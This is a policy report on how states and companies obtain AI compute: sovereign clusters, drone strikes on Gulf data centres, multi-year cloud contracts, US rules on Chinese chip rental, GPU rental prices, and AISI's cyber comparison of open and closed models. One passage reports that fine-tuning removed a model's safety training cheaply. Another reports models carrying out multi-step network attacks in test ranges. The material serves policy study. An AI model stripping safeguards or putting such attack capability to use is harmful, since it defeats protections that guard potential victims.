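Secrecy is the most obvious benefit. A state can disconnect its own cluster from the internet, admit only cleared staff and train a model on intelligence reports or weapons data. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which let the government use them for nuclear-security work without sending secrets to the company's data centres. A state doesn't strictly need to own the cluster, because some commercial clouds have separate regions for secret work, but those clouds belong to companies from very few countries, and most states without a national machine would have to trust an American one.

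A state can also put urgent work first on its own cluster. In March 2020 the White House gave coronavirus researchers priority on government supercomputers, including Summit, through a consortium. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other companies also volunteered capacity, so the episode doesn't prove that a government needs its own machines. But the government could commit time on its machines without asking anyone, while a country that rents has to hope that its provider will serve it before larger customers when demand surges.

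A smaller country's strongest reason to build a sovereign cluster is probably to prevent its access to AI from being cut off from abroad. But a cluster protects a country from another withdrawal like Fable's only if the country has an open-weight model to run on it. It also doesn't help if its operator is foreign and subject to the same government as the model's provider, as is the case for many "sovereign" data centres in Richardson's sample.

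The protection is temporary because chips age. Since August 2024, the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. If that continues, a cluster that equals the record on its opening day will have about a thirty-fifth of the record three years later. The chips will still run, and the cluster may still be good enough for a hospital system or a tax office, but it will be too small to train a leading model. Summit, the most powerful AI supercomputer of 2019, had been shut down by the end of 2024.

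### Attacks on data centres in the Gulf

Even a cluster that nobody can legally switch off is vulnerable to physical attack. In early March 2026, after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates, and another drone struck close to one in Bahrain. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) quotes Amazon's account of structural damage, power loss and further damage from the water used to fight fires.

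Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, separate sites that are supposed to fail independently. In Bahrain, the loss of a second zone in April took the whole region offline. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones six months after the attack. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported Iran's claim in July to have destroyed the site with cruise missiles, but the region had already been offline for months.

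These were general-purpose data centres, and it is unclear how much AI hardware they held. The 2023 census found that none of the five Nvidia chips it covered were on offer in either country. But large AI sites are no harder to damage, and they are easier to find. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a target and showed it on a map next to an air base used by American forces.

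The Emirates have apparently taken the threat seriously. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report, based on six unnamed people, that planners want to replace the single ten-square-mile campus with smaller sites across the country. They have discussed underground halls, air defences and mountain bunkers for the most sensitive military work. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan, its cost or its timetable. Work at the original campus has continued, so at least the first phase seems to be going ahead there.

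Dispersing chips for safety also reduces a country's ability to train AI models, because large training runs need closely linked chips. The country keeps most of its ability to use AI in a war, however, so dispersal makes sense for a small country that was never going to train a leading model.

The strikes also weaken the usual argument for keeping everything at home. Most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf recovered by moving to cloud regions in other countries, with the help of backups, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026). A government whose only cluster is in its capital does not have that option. A state under missile attack may therefore face less risk from relying on a foreign company than from keeping its computing at home. Ukraine reached this conclusion in 2022, when it changed its law to let government data leave the country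 and copied much of it to foreign clouds.

### The case for and against

Nagar and Eaves make the best case for public clusters, which is about science more than war. Universities and non-profits produce knowledge that everyone can use, so they cannot earn back the price of chips from their results. Companies can earn it back, so they outbid them for chips. Nagar and Eaves argue that without public compute, academic science will lose access to a tool that it increasingly needs. This is a good reason for governments to pay for computing time but a weaker one for them to own the machines, since a grant for rented chips would serve a biologist just as well.

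In *Sovereign Cloud–AI Conundrum*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Whyman (2025) argues that strict sovereignty rules raise costs, slow growth and reduce innovation. He also points out that a country can have sovereign AI without a sovereign cloud. A government can keep control of its own model and data on rented machines if it accepts the risk of losing access to those machines. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that countries behind the frontier may gain more from adopting AI quickly than from owning every layer of it. American cloud companies would benefit if other governments followed such advice, so those governments have reason to check the costs themselves, although the companies' interest doesn't make the cost argument wrong.

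A government that spends a few billion on a cluster is still far behind the leading companies, and falls further behind each year. EuroHPC's seven-year budget is about a sixth of the $50 billion that OpenAI committed to spend on compute in 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's figures.

Idle chips worsen the economics of a sovereign cluster. A cluster is worth its cost only if people use it nearly all the time, and a company with millions of customers can arrange this more easily than a ministry. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025, citing Chinese media, that up to 80% of China's newly built computing capacity was unused, partly because local governments and investors had rushed to build without customers. That figure may no longer hold. An emergency reserve needs some spare capacity, but a state can get most of the benefit by lending the chips to researchers and taking them back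 in a crisis.

National clusters are therefore poor value for a country trying to build the best model, but much better value as insurance. For that purpose, a country needs enough chips to run a good open-weight model for the services that must not stop, plus spare parts and a second site out of range of the first. One or two clusters the size of Isambard-AI might be enough for a medium-sized country. A gigafactory is harder to justify as insurance, unless its backers can find enough paying customers to use it fully before the chips are out of date.

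## Reserved capacity from large cloud companies

The biggest customers for AI chips rent them for years at a time. By far the largest of these customers are OpenAI and Anthropic.

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the signed contracts for AI computing that the newsletter tracks. By mid-November, OpenAI had signed for $730 billion and Anthropic for $672 billion, while Microsoft was third with $71 billion. These totals count contracts at face value, including "up to" amounts that the customer may never spend, so they overstate what the two companies are certain to pay.

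### What a contract contains

A reservation fixes a period, a price and an amount of capacity, often stated in gigawatts of electrical power because the chips may not exist yet. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026).

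The hardware is usually dedicated, meaning the provider reserves particular machines for one customer. A large customer may get a whole site. In May 2026 Anthropic took over all the capacity of Colossus 1, a Memphis site that now belongs to SpaceX. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, connected by fast links.

Most of the big contracts also have a minimum payment. If Anthropic spends less than the agreed minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The customer therefore carries the risk of ordering too much, and in return the provider can afford to build.

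| Customer and supplier | Size | Period | Known ways out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Oracle | About $300 billion | Five years | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | $250 billion | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Anthropic and Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Serious breach by Google that it fails to correct |
| Anthropic and Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Serious breach by Amazon that it fails to correct |
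| Anthropic and Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Breach by Microsoft, or capacity it has not delivered |
| Anthropic and SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Much more is public about Anthropic's contracts than about OpenAI's because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares and had to describe its contracts to American regulators. OpenAI has made no such filing. Outsiders know about its contracts from its suppliers' filings and company announcements, which don't show whether OpenAI can cancel $688 billion of the total.

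At full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, its contract with SpaceX costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. The contract minimums for Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year combined. SpaceX may soon be Anthropic's most expensive supplier, and it is also the one that can leave most easily. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Musk as saying that SpaceX, not Anthropic, asked for the short contract term.

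### Late delivery, breach and default

When a contract covers chips that have not been installed, delivery can be delayed because the supplier may still have to borrow money, find a site, connect it to the grid and obtain permits. About $214 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on conditions of this kind or are open to termination, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). For example, $34.9 billion of one contract with the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its building. Anthropic warns investors that suppliers who cannot get financing may deliver late, raise the price or deliver nothing.

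When a supplier fails to deliver, the customer normally does not have to pay and may claim damages. But a developer that planned a training run for March still has to find tens of thousands of linked chips elsewhere, probably at a higher price.

If a customer stops paying, the provider can suspend the service and rent the machines to someone else. Finding a new customer is easy in a shortage, and SpaceX told American regulators that it could readily find others for Anthropic's capacity. It would be much harder after a collapse in demand, when the provider would still owe its lenders for the buildings and chips.

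Both developers have committed to spending more than they now earn. Anthropic's total commitments, including leases that run as late as 2045, had reached $900.9 billion by November, with $70.7 billion due within a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion. With $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, the company appears to have enough for the next year's payments. Meeting the later commitments depends on growth, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that many of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

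OpenAI's contract with Oracle raises the same doubt. Scott (2026), in *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts*, gives its length as five years, which makes the average $60 billion a year. That is more than the roughly $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute from all its suppliers in 2026. Oracle insisted in November that it had all the funding it needed to fulfil the contract, which addresses whether Oracle can build the data centres but not whether OpenAI can pay for them.

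### Shorter bookings

Cloud companies also sell reservations to customers with much less money. Amazon's Capacity Blocks, introduced in 2023, let a customer book up to 64 servers with eight chips each for between a day and about six months, paid in advance. The booking guarantees that the chips will be available on the agreed date, which ordinary hourly rental does not. When it ends, the customer can book again only if chips are free.

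A block of 512 chips is enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one. Training a leading model on it would take decades of repeated bookings.

Some large reservations are short. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on compute under short-term commitments, about half its total spending on compute and infrastructure. It told investors that this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic did not name the supplier, but SpaceX received almost exactly the same amount that quarter from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. A rich company can therefore get a very large amount of compute within months, at a premium, if a competitor has spare capacity.

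### What it takes to train and serve a leading model

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, using about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. The run's chip count, duration and cost can be roughly estimated from an older run that its developer described in detail.

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 with about 38 septillion FLOP, using up to 16,384 H100s. The run took 30.8 million H100-hours, so each chip did about a third of the 16-bit arithmetic it could have done in theory. Waiting for data, exchanging results and recovering from faults took up the rest of the time. GPT-6 Astra needed about 25 times as many FLOP, or roughly 760 million H100-hours at the same efficiency.

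A cluster equal to 300,000 H100s would finish this in about three and a half months. Anthropic's first contracts with SpaceX cover a similar number of chips, 325,000, some of them faster than an H100. A block of 512 H100s would need about 170 years.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet grew from 386,000 H100e to 1.74 million during 2025, and its figures imply that OpenAI spent around $17 billion on compute that year, or about $2 per H100e-hour. At that rate, GPT-6 Astra's training run would have cost about $1.6 billion. The true figure could easily be half or double this. Newer chips can train faster by using less precise numbers, which would lower the cost, but the later stages of training often use chips less efficiently than Llama's main run did, which would raise it.

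Even $1.6 billion is only about 3% of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. Experiments cost far more than final training runs. Epoch AI earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models accounted for only around a tenth of that. An actor that could afford one leading run but no experiments would have to know the right training recipe beforehand. Part of the recipe is available from published research and open-weight models, but the leading companies keep the rest secret.

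Serving the model to the public takes about as many chips as research does. If OpenAI used half its compute for inference at the end of 2025, it had about one H100 equivalent for every thousand of its roughly one billion users. The chips can be spread over many sites because each request needs only a few. Reserved capacity suits this work because demand is large and fairly steady. An actor that wants to run a model only for its own purposes, such as an intelligence agency, needs a small fraction of this capacity.

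### Armed forces as customers

Armed forces reserve commercial capacity too, but on a smaller scale. The main American contract is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability. In December 2022 the Defense Department chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to supply cloud services, including for secret data, for up to $9 billion until 2028. The four companies compete for individual orders. In 2021, after a long legal dispute with Amazon, the department cancelled an earlier plan to give Microsoft a single contract worth up to $10 billion.

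The $9 billion ceiling covers more than five years and includes many services unrelated to AI. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The world's richest military is therefore a minor customer of its suppliers, and in a shortage it would have to rely more on its legal powers than on its spending.

Israel's military turned to commercial cloud providers for more capacity after the ground invasion of Gaza began in late October 2023. Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, who commanded the army's central computing unit, told a conference near Tel Aviv in July 2024 that so many people had started using the army's internal cloud that it became overloaded. She said the commercial providers' most important advantage was their AI services. +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published her remarks that August.

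The Associated Press later used internal company documents to measure part of the increase. In March 2024 the Israeli military's use of AI services from Microsoft and OpenAI was nearly 200 times what it had been in the week before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The data it stored on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes by July 2024. The 200-fold rise may be less dramatic than it sounds, since the starting level could have been very low. The growth in stored data is probably a better measure of how much the military's overall use of Microsoft's cloud increased.

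Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, had made the move earlier. In 2022 it began storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Microsoft's cloud, according to an August 2025 investigation by the Guardian, +972 and Local Call. Sources said the military's own servers had too little storage and computing power for the calls of a whole population. As much as 8,000 terabytes of the material was in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands.

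Microsoft opened an inquiry after the report. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft had checked its own business records, but not the customer's data, and found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's account. A provider can evidently sell storage and AI services to an intelligence agency for years without knowing, or finding out, how the agency uses them.

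The withdrawal ended the unit's use of those services, but the unit had already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. It did so within days of the Guardian's first report, about seven weeks before Smith's announcement. The Guardian's sources expected the recordings to go to Amazon's cloud, though Amazon did not confirm this. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military and continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel. An Israeli security official told reporters that the army's operations had suffered no damage. The official had a reason to play down the loss, but the claim is plausible because the unit had a warning, time to move and at least one other large provider to move to.

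The decision still caused difficulties for Unit 8200, because moving thousands of terabytes is slow and expensive, and software written for one company's AI services often needs changes before it works with another's. A unit that lost its provider without warning in the middle of an operation, or that had no second provider, would have been much worse off.

### Chinese companies and chips abroad

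Unit 8200 lost its services because its provider objected. Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad face objections from the US government instead, while their providers are keen to keep them as customers.

This kind of rental was legal for years. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that could not buy advanced Nvidia chips could rent them in Malaysia. Chinese firms came to dominate the rental market in South-East Asia, according to *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026).

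Moonshot reportedly tried several ways to get access to Nvidia chips. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused it of using GB300 chips in Thailand, probably for training, and of acquiring servers with the same chips (ChinaTechNews, *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*, 2026). In early November it was reportedly looking for capacity at European cloud companies (Hess, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, 2026). Bloomberg also obtained documents, which Moonshot disputes, showing a deal to rent 32 servers with banned B300 chips inside China (Stan, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, 2026).

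Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required companies to get a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to certain foreign-linked companies. These are companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, or in certain other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting around the controls on shipments by renting in third countries.

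"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several that work together as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for buyers headquartered in the United States.

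A Chinese company can still rent a few hundred chips, which is enough to run a good model for many users or to do small experiments. It could also rent a few hundred in each of several unconnected data centres, which would help it serve customers but be of little use for a large training run. The threshold is therefore well placed to stop Chinese companies from training leading models, but much less effective against an actor that only wants to use one.

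Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The US government cannot switch off a chip in Johor, but it can block further shipments to its owner. This threat is stronger for companies that plan to grow than for those content with the chips they have. Morrison Foerster thinks that some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier rentals are open to challenge.

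Moonshot responded within days by scrapping a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. Asian data centres began to offer their capacity to American customers, and rents for the B300 fell (Stan, 2026, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers*). Malaysia also advised its data centres not to serve seven companies on American blacklists, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

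Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu's next large model, which the company had hoped to release by the end of 2026, could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or later. American developers have also contributed to that delay by getting better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers.

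These forecasts are uncertain. They come from unnamed people, and Moonshot's assumes a complete loss of access, whereas the rule allows small rentals and some licences. The companies could also find more chips at home, from Huawei or from smugglers. But Moonshot dropped the Indonesian deal quickly, which suggests that it takes the rule seriously. A six-month delay would matter a good deal, because the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, were only about four months behind the leaders in early 2026. Moonshot would still have the models it has already trained and could go on running them on far fewer chips.

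### Reservation compared with ownership

For an American developer in normal times, a reservation is about as good as ownership, and in some ways better. OpenAI carried out the largest known training run on machines it did not own. It did not have to raise the full price of the chips in advance or learn to build power stations, and when the contract ends, Oracle will be left with the old chips. Oracle has borrowed and built on the strength of the contract, so it has strong reason not to drop its largest AI customer.

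The difference between reserving machines and owning them matters when the supplier has a better use for them. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all develop AI models that compete with Anthropic's. Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers could put their own needs first and could learn about its plans from its orders (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). To reduce these risks, it spreads its work over several suppliers and types of chip. It has also started to lease chips in data centres set aside for it, under a programme called Anthropic Direct, which is closer to ownership than reserving cloud capacity is.

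A 90-day notice period is shorter than the training run estimated above, so a supplier could give notice when a run began and take the chips back before it finished. The developer could save its progress and continue elsewhere, but only if it could find another cluster of the same size. Anthropic would find that hard because of the same shortage that makes it easy for SpaceX to find another customer.

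Governments can also interfere with owners, by refusing export licences or seizing a data centre. But the owner of a working cluster can usually keep using it during a legal dispute, while a tenant has to persuade the provider to keep the service running. The provider also has to consider its other customers and its own relations with the US government.

Some customers try to prevent suspension by contract. Israel's government has a separate $1.2 billion agreement with Google and Amazon, called Project Nimbus. The Guardian reported in October 2025 that it forbids the companies from suspending Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. Such a clause would have prohibited Microsoft's suspension of services a month earlier. It would be little help against an American order to suspend access, because a company can't promise a customer that it will disobey its own government.

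## Cloud capacity rented by the hour

Most people who need AI chips for a short job use burst cloud, which means they open an account, accept the provider's standard terms and pay by the hour. Few customers are important enough to negotiate with Google or Amazon over suspension. Burst cloud customers get only the chips that are free at the time but, unlike API customers, they decide what to run on the machine and can alter the model.

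### Terms of rental

Large providers rent the same machines on two sets of terms. An on-demand customer pays the full price and keeps the machine until they shut it down. An interruptible or "spot" customer pays less for spare capacity, which the provider can take back. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, gives two minutes' warning. Interruptible machines suit work that divides into independent pieces, such as sorting a million documents, because losing one machine delays only its own piece. In a large training run, losing one machine usually stops all the others until a replacement has loaded the last saved copy of the model.

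New customers often cannot rent AI chips from a large provider straight away. *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2*, in AWS's guide to its European cloud, lists a default quota of zero for the family of machines with its most powerful Nvidia chips and for those with Amazon's own Trainium chips, so customers have to request a higher quota. The quotas probably exist to stop people running up bills they cannot pay, but they also make it hard for an unknown account to place a sudden large order.

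Smaller GPU clouds, such as Runpod and Lambda, tend to have fewer formalities. Marketplaces such as Vast.ai and Akash are often the cheapest option. They mostly match renters with other people's idle machines, which may belong to a data-centre company or to someone with a few gaming cards. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated in October 2026) lists H100s from $1.49 an hour on Vast.ai to $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure. People who rent a cheap machine may know nothing about its owner, whom they have to trust with physical access to it.

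### Prices and shortages in 2026

Chips were hard to rent in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes on-demand capacity as sold out for every type of chip, with customers refusing to give up machines they already had. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. An actor that had planned to rent chips when it needed them might have found none available at a price it could afford.

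By late November the market had loosened. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. SpaceX cut its rent for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15–$15.50 per chip-hour to $10–$12, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that draws on SemiAnalysis and press reports. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s. Rents for the B300, a Blackwell chip, had fallen 24% since mid-October, but from a high level. The B200, a slightly older Blackwell chip, still cost 48% more to rent than in late August.

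The price of one chip-hour depends heavily on the seller and the terms. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October customers paid neoclouds $2.74 for an H100, while the median of 36 advertised offers was $3.53. Amazon charged $5.97 for an H100 in one of its short advance bookings. Newer chips cost more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the B200 at $9.52 and the B300 at $10.85 on 28 November, while AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists the B300 at $14.04 in most regions.

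These figures are not fully consistent. Parekh gives a market rate of $6.53 for the H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. The extra memory can hardly justify more than twice the price, so the two indexes probably cover different kinds of deal, and rents may also have risen between the two dates. In *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, written for Akash, Narahari (2026) finds that most offers of a single H100 cost between $2 and $7 an hour. That range is a safer guide than any one index.

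A B200 has about 2.3 times the rated speed of an H100, so at $9.52 an hour it costs about $4.20 per H100e-hour. OpenAI paid roughly $2 in 2025. Some of the difference comes from the rise in rents since then, but small customers also pay more because they can stop renting at any time.

### What three budgets buy

The table uses median advertised prices of $3.53 an hour for an H100 and $9.52 for a B200. It leaves out discounts for large orders and the costs of storage, staff and failed attempts, which can add a lot.

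| Budget | H100-hours | B200-hours | What the H100-hours amount to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 283 | 105 | Eight chips for a day and a half |
| $100,000 | 28,300 | 10,500 | Eight chips for nearly five months, or 512 chips for 55 hours |
| $10 million | 2.8 million | 1.05 million | 1,000 chips for about four months |

At the efficiency Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, $10 million would pay for about eleven training runs the size of the one for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model of 2020. It would pay for 9% of the largest Llama 3.1 run and less than 0.5% of GPT-6 Astra's. Hourly rental is therefore a poor way to train a leading model, even for a buyer with several million dollars.

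### Linked clusters at short notice

An order for 512 linked chips is much harder to fill than 512 separate orders for one chip each. Customers come and go, so the free chips at any moment are scattered across buildings and companies. To assemble a linked block, a provider has to hold machines idle as they become free until it has enough side by side, and it will want an advance booking to make that worthwhile.

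Amazon handles this through its Capacity Blocks, the short reservations described earlier. Customers can book them up to eight weeks ahead (AWS, 2026), and Amazon places the machines close together on a fast network, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*. A customer who needs 512 chips tomorrow may have to wait if the chips must be linked, but can otherwise collect them from several sellers.

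The links between machines matter because chips exchange a lot of data during training. In the simplest method, every machine computes a correction to the whole model and shares it with the others after each step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one correction takes about 140 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. Sending it takes about three seconds over a 400-gigabit link in a data centre but almost 19 minutes over a one-gigabit internet connection, and a training run repeats the exchange many thousands of times.

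Developers can partly get around this by exchanging results less often. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. The model was tiny by the standards of the leading companies, and each site still had eight chips linked together.

Prices also reflect the difference. Elon Musk said in late November that rents were falling for deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). SpaceX rents out chips and benefits if investors believe demand is strong, but its own price cut for small clusters supports Musk's claim that rents for smaller deployments were falling.

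### Adapting and running an open-weight model

Hourly rental is much better suited to models that someone else has already trained. Adapting a model to a language, a company's documents or a narrow task takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train it, because the developer changes only some of its parameters or adds a small set of new ones. In 2023 Dettmers and colleagues adapted a model with 65 billion parameters in 24 hours on a single data-centre chip. A customer could rent that much computing today for less than $100.

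Removing a model's safeguards also costs little. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid most of the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200, far less than Meta had spent on that training. A customer with API access normally cannot change a model this thoroughly without the provider's knowledge.

Running a near-frontier model privately costs more than adapting a small one, since the whole model has to fit in the chips' memory. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters, which take up about a terabyte when stored as 8-bit numbers. A server with eight B300 chips has around 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough for the model and its working data. AWS rents this server for $112.32 an hour, so $1,000 pays for about nine hours and $100,000 for about 37 days. A company or a well-organised criminal group can afford this, and a determined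 individual can afford it for short periods.

### The AI Security Institute's comparison

The value of such a server depends on how good the downloadable models are. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open and closed models on cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two contenders for the best open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For each, the researchers looked for the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

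The first test had 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out what unfamiliar software does. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and eight for an expert with more than ten years'. Each model had five attempts at every task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each.

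GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Each model matched the same counterparts when AISI used all 96 of its tasks and allowed 50 million tokens per task.

The second test used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to plan and carry out a long attack without help. The main one, "The Last Ones", is a company network of about 20 machines, and the attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

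GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the strongest cybersecurity models even when it came out. Results on the other ranges were broadly similar.

AISI concludes that open-weight models trailed by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in its unpublished tests of models released between January and September 2025. The newer estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro, whose result on the range implies a lag of more than seven months. The comparison includes so few models that one strong release can narrow the gap by several months, so the trend is less certain than the lag. Epoch AI's general estimate of about four months, based on different tests, makes the lower end of AISI's estimate more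 believable.

The cost differences were larger than the differences in ability.

| Model | A run of 100 million tokens | Comparison on tasks that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 per task, against $6.12 for GLM-5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 per task, against $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| GLM-5.2 | About $46 | $6.12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

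These are the developers' advertised API prices. AISI used other companies to run the open-weight models, so its costs may have differed. Anyone who instead rents chips to run the models privately pays for the server even when it is idle. One hour of Amazon's eight-chip server costs more than a 100-million-token run on any of the four models. Renting privately makes sense only for someone who has enough work to keep the server busy or who will pay extra to avoid being watched.

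That premium has grown. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, shows that chip rents rose during 2026 while token prices fell, partly because of cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Users who had no need for secrecy therefore had less and less reason to rent a machine.

The ranges had no active defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. AISI also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long plan. On the other hand, it made little effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, which probably made them look slightly weaker than they are. Their safeguards barely hindered the tests.

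At the time of the comparison, no open-weight model had yet matched the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI warns that the lag of four to seven months behind earlier models does not predict how soon open models will catch up with those two. AISI planned to test Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the same way once Moonshot released the weights, which the company had promised for the end of July.

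### What a provider can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that a cloud company can calculate an upper limit on the size of a customer's training run from billing records alone. They think technical data, such as how heavily the customer uses the chips and the network, could also help the company distinguish training from inference.

Providers generally do not read what their customers store or run, for contractual, legal and business reasons. To a provider, a server that answers questions for a hospital looks much like one that writes fraudulent emails, since both run a model for many hours on eight chips. The provider will probably learn of the fraud only when a victim or the police report it.

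The main way a provider could address small-scale misuse is therefore to identify its customers. Banks have long had to do this under "know your customer" rules. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes similar duties for cloud companies, but only for customers who use enough compute to develop the most advanced models. Providers would check who these customers are, keep records and report suspicious cases to the government.

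American governments have come close to requiring such checks several times. In January 2021, on his last full day in office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules for identifying foreign cloud customers. The rules it proposed three years later would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify each foreign customer's identity, including a company's real owners, and to report any that trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

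In January 2025, Trump revoked the order by President Biden that had created the reporting duty. The identification duty came from Trump's own order, which remained in force, but the department had not issued a final rule by the end of 2025. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a very large model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

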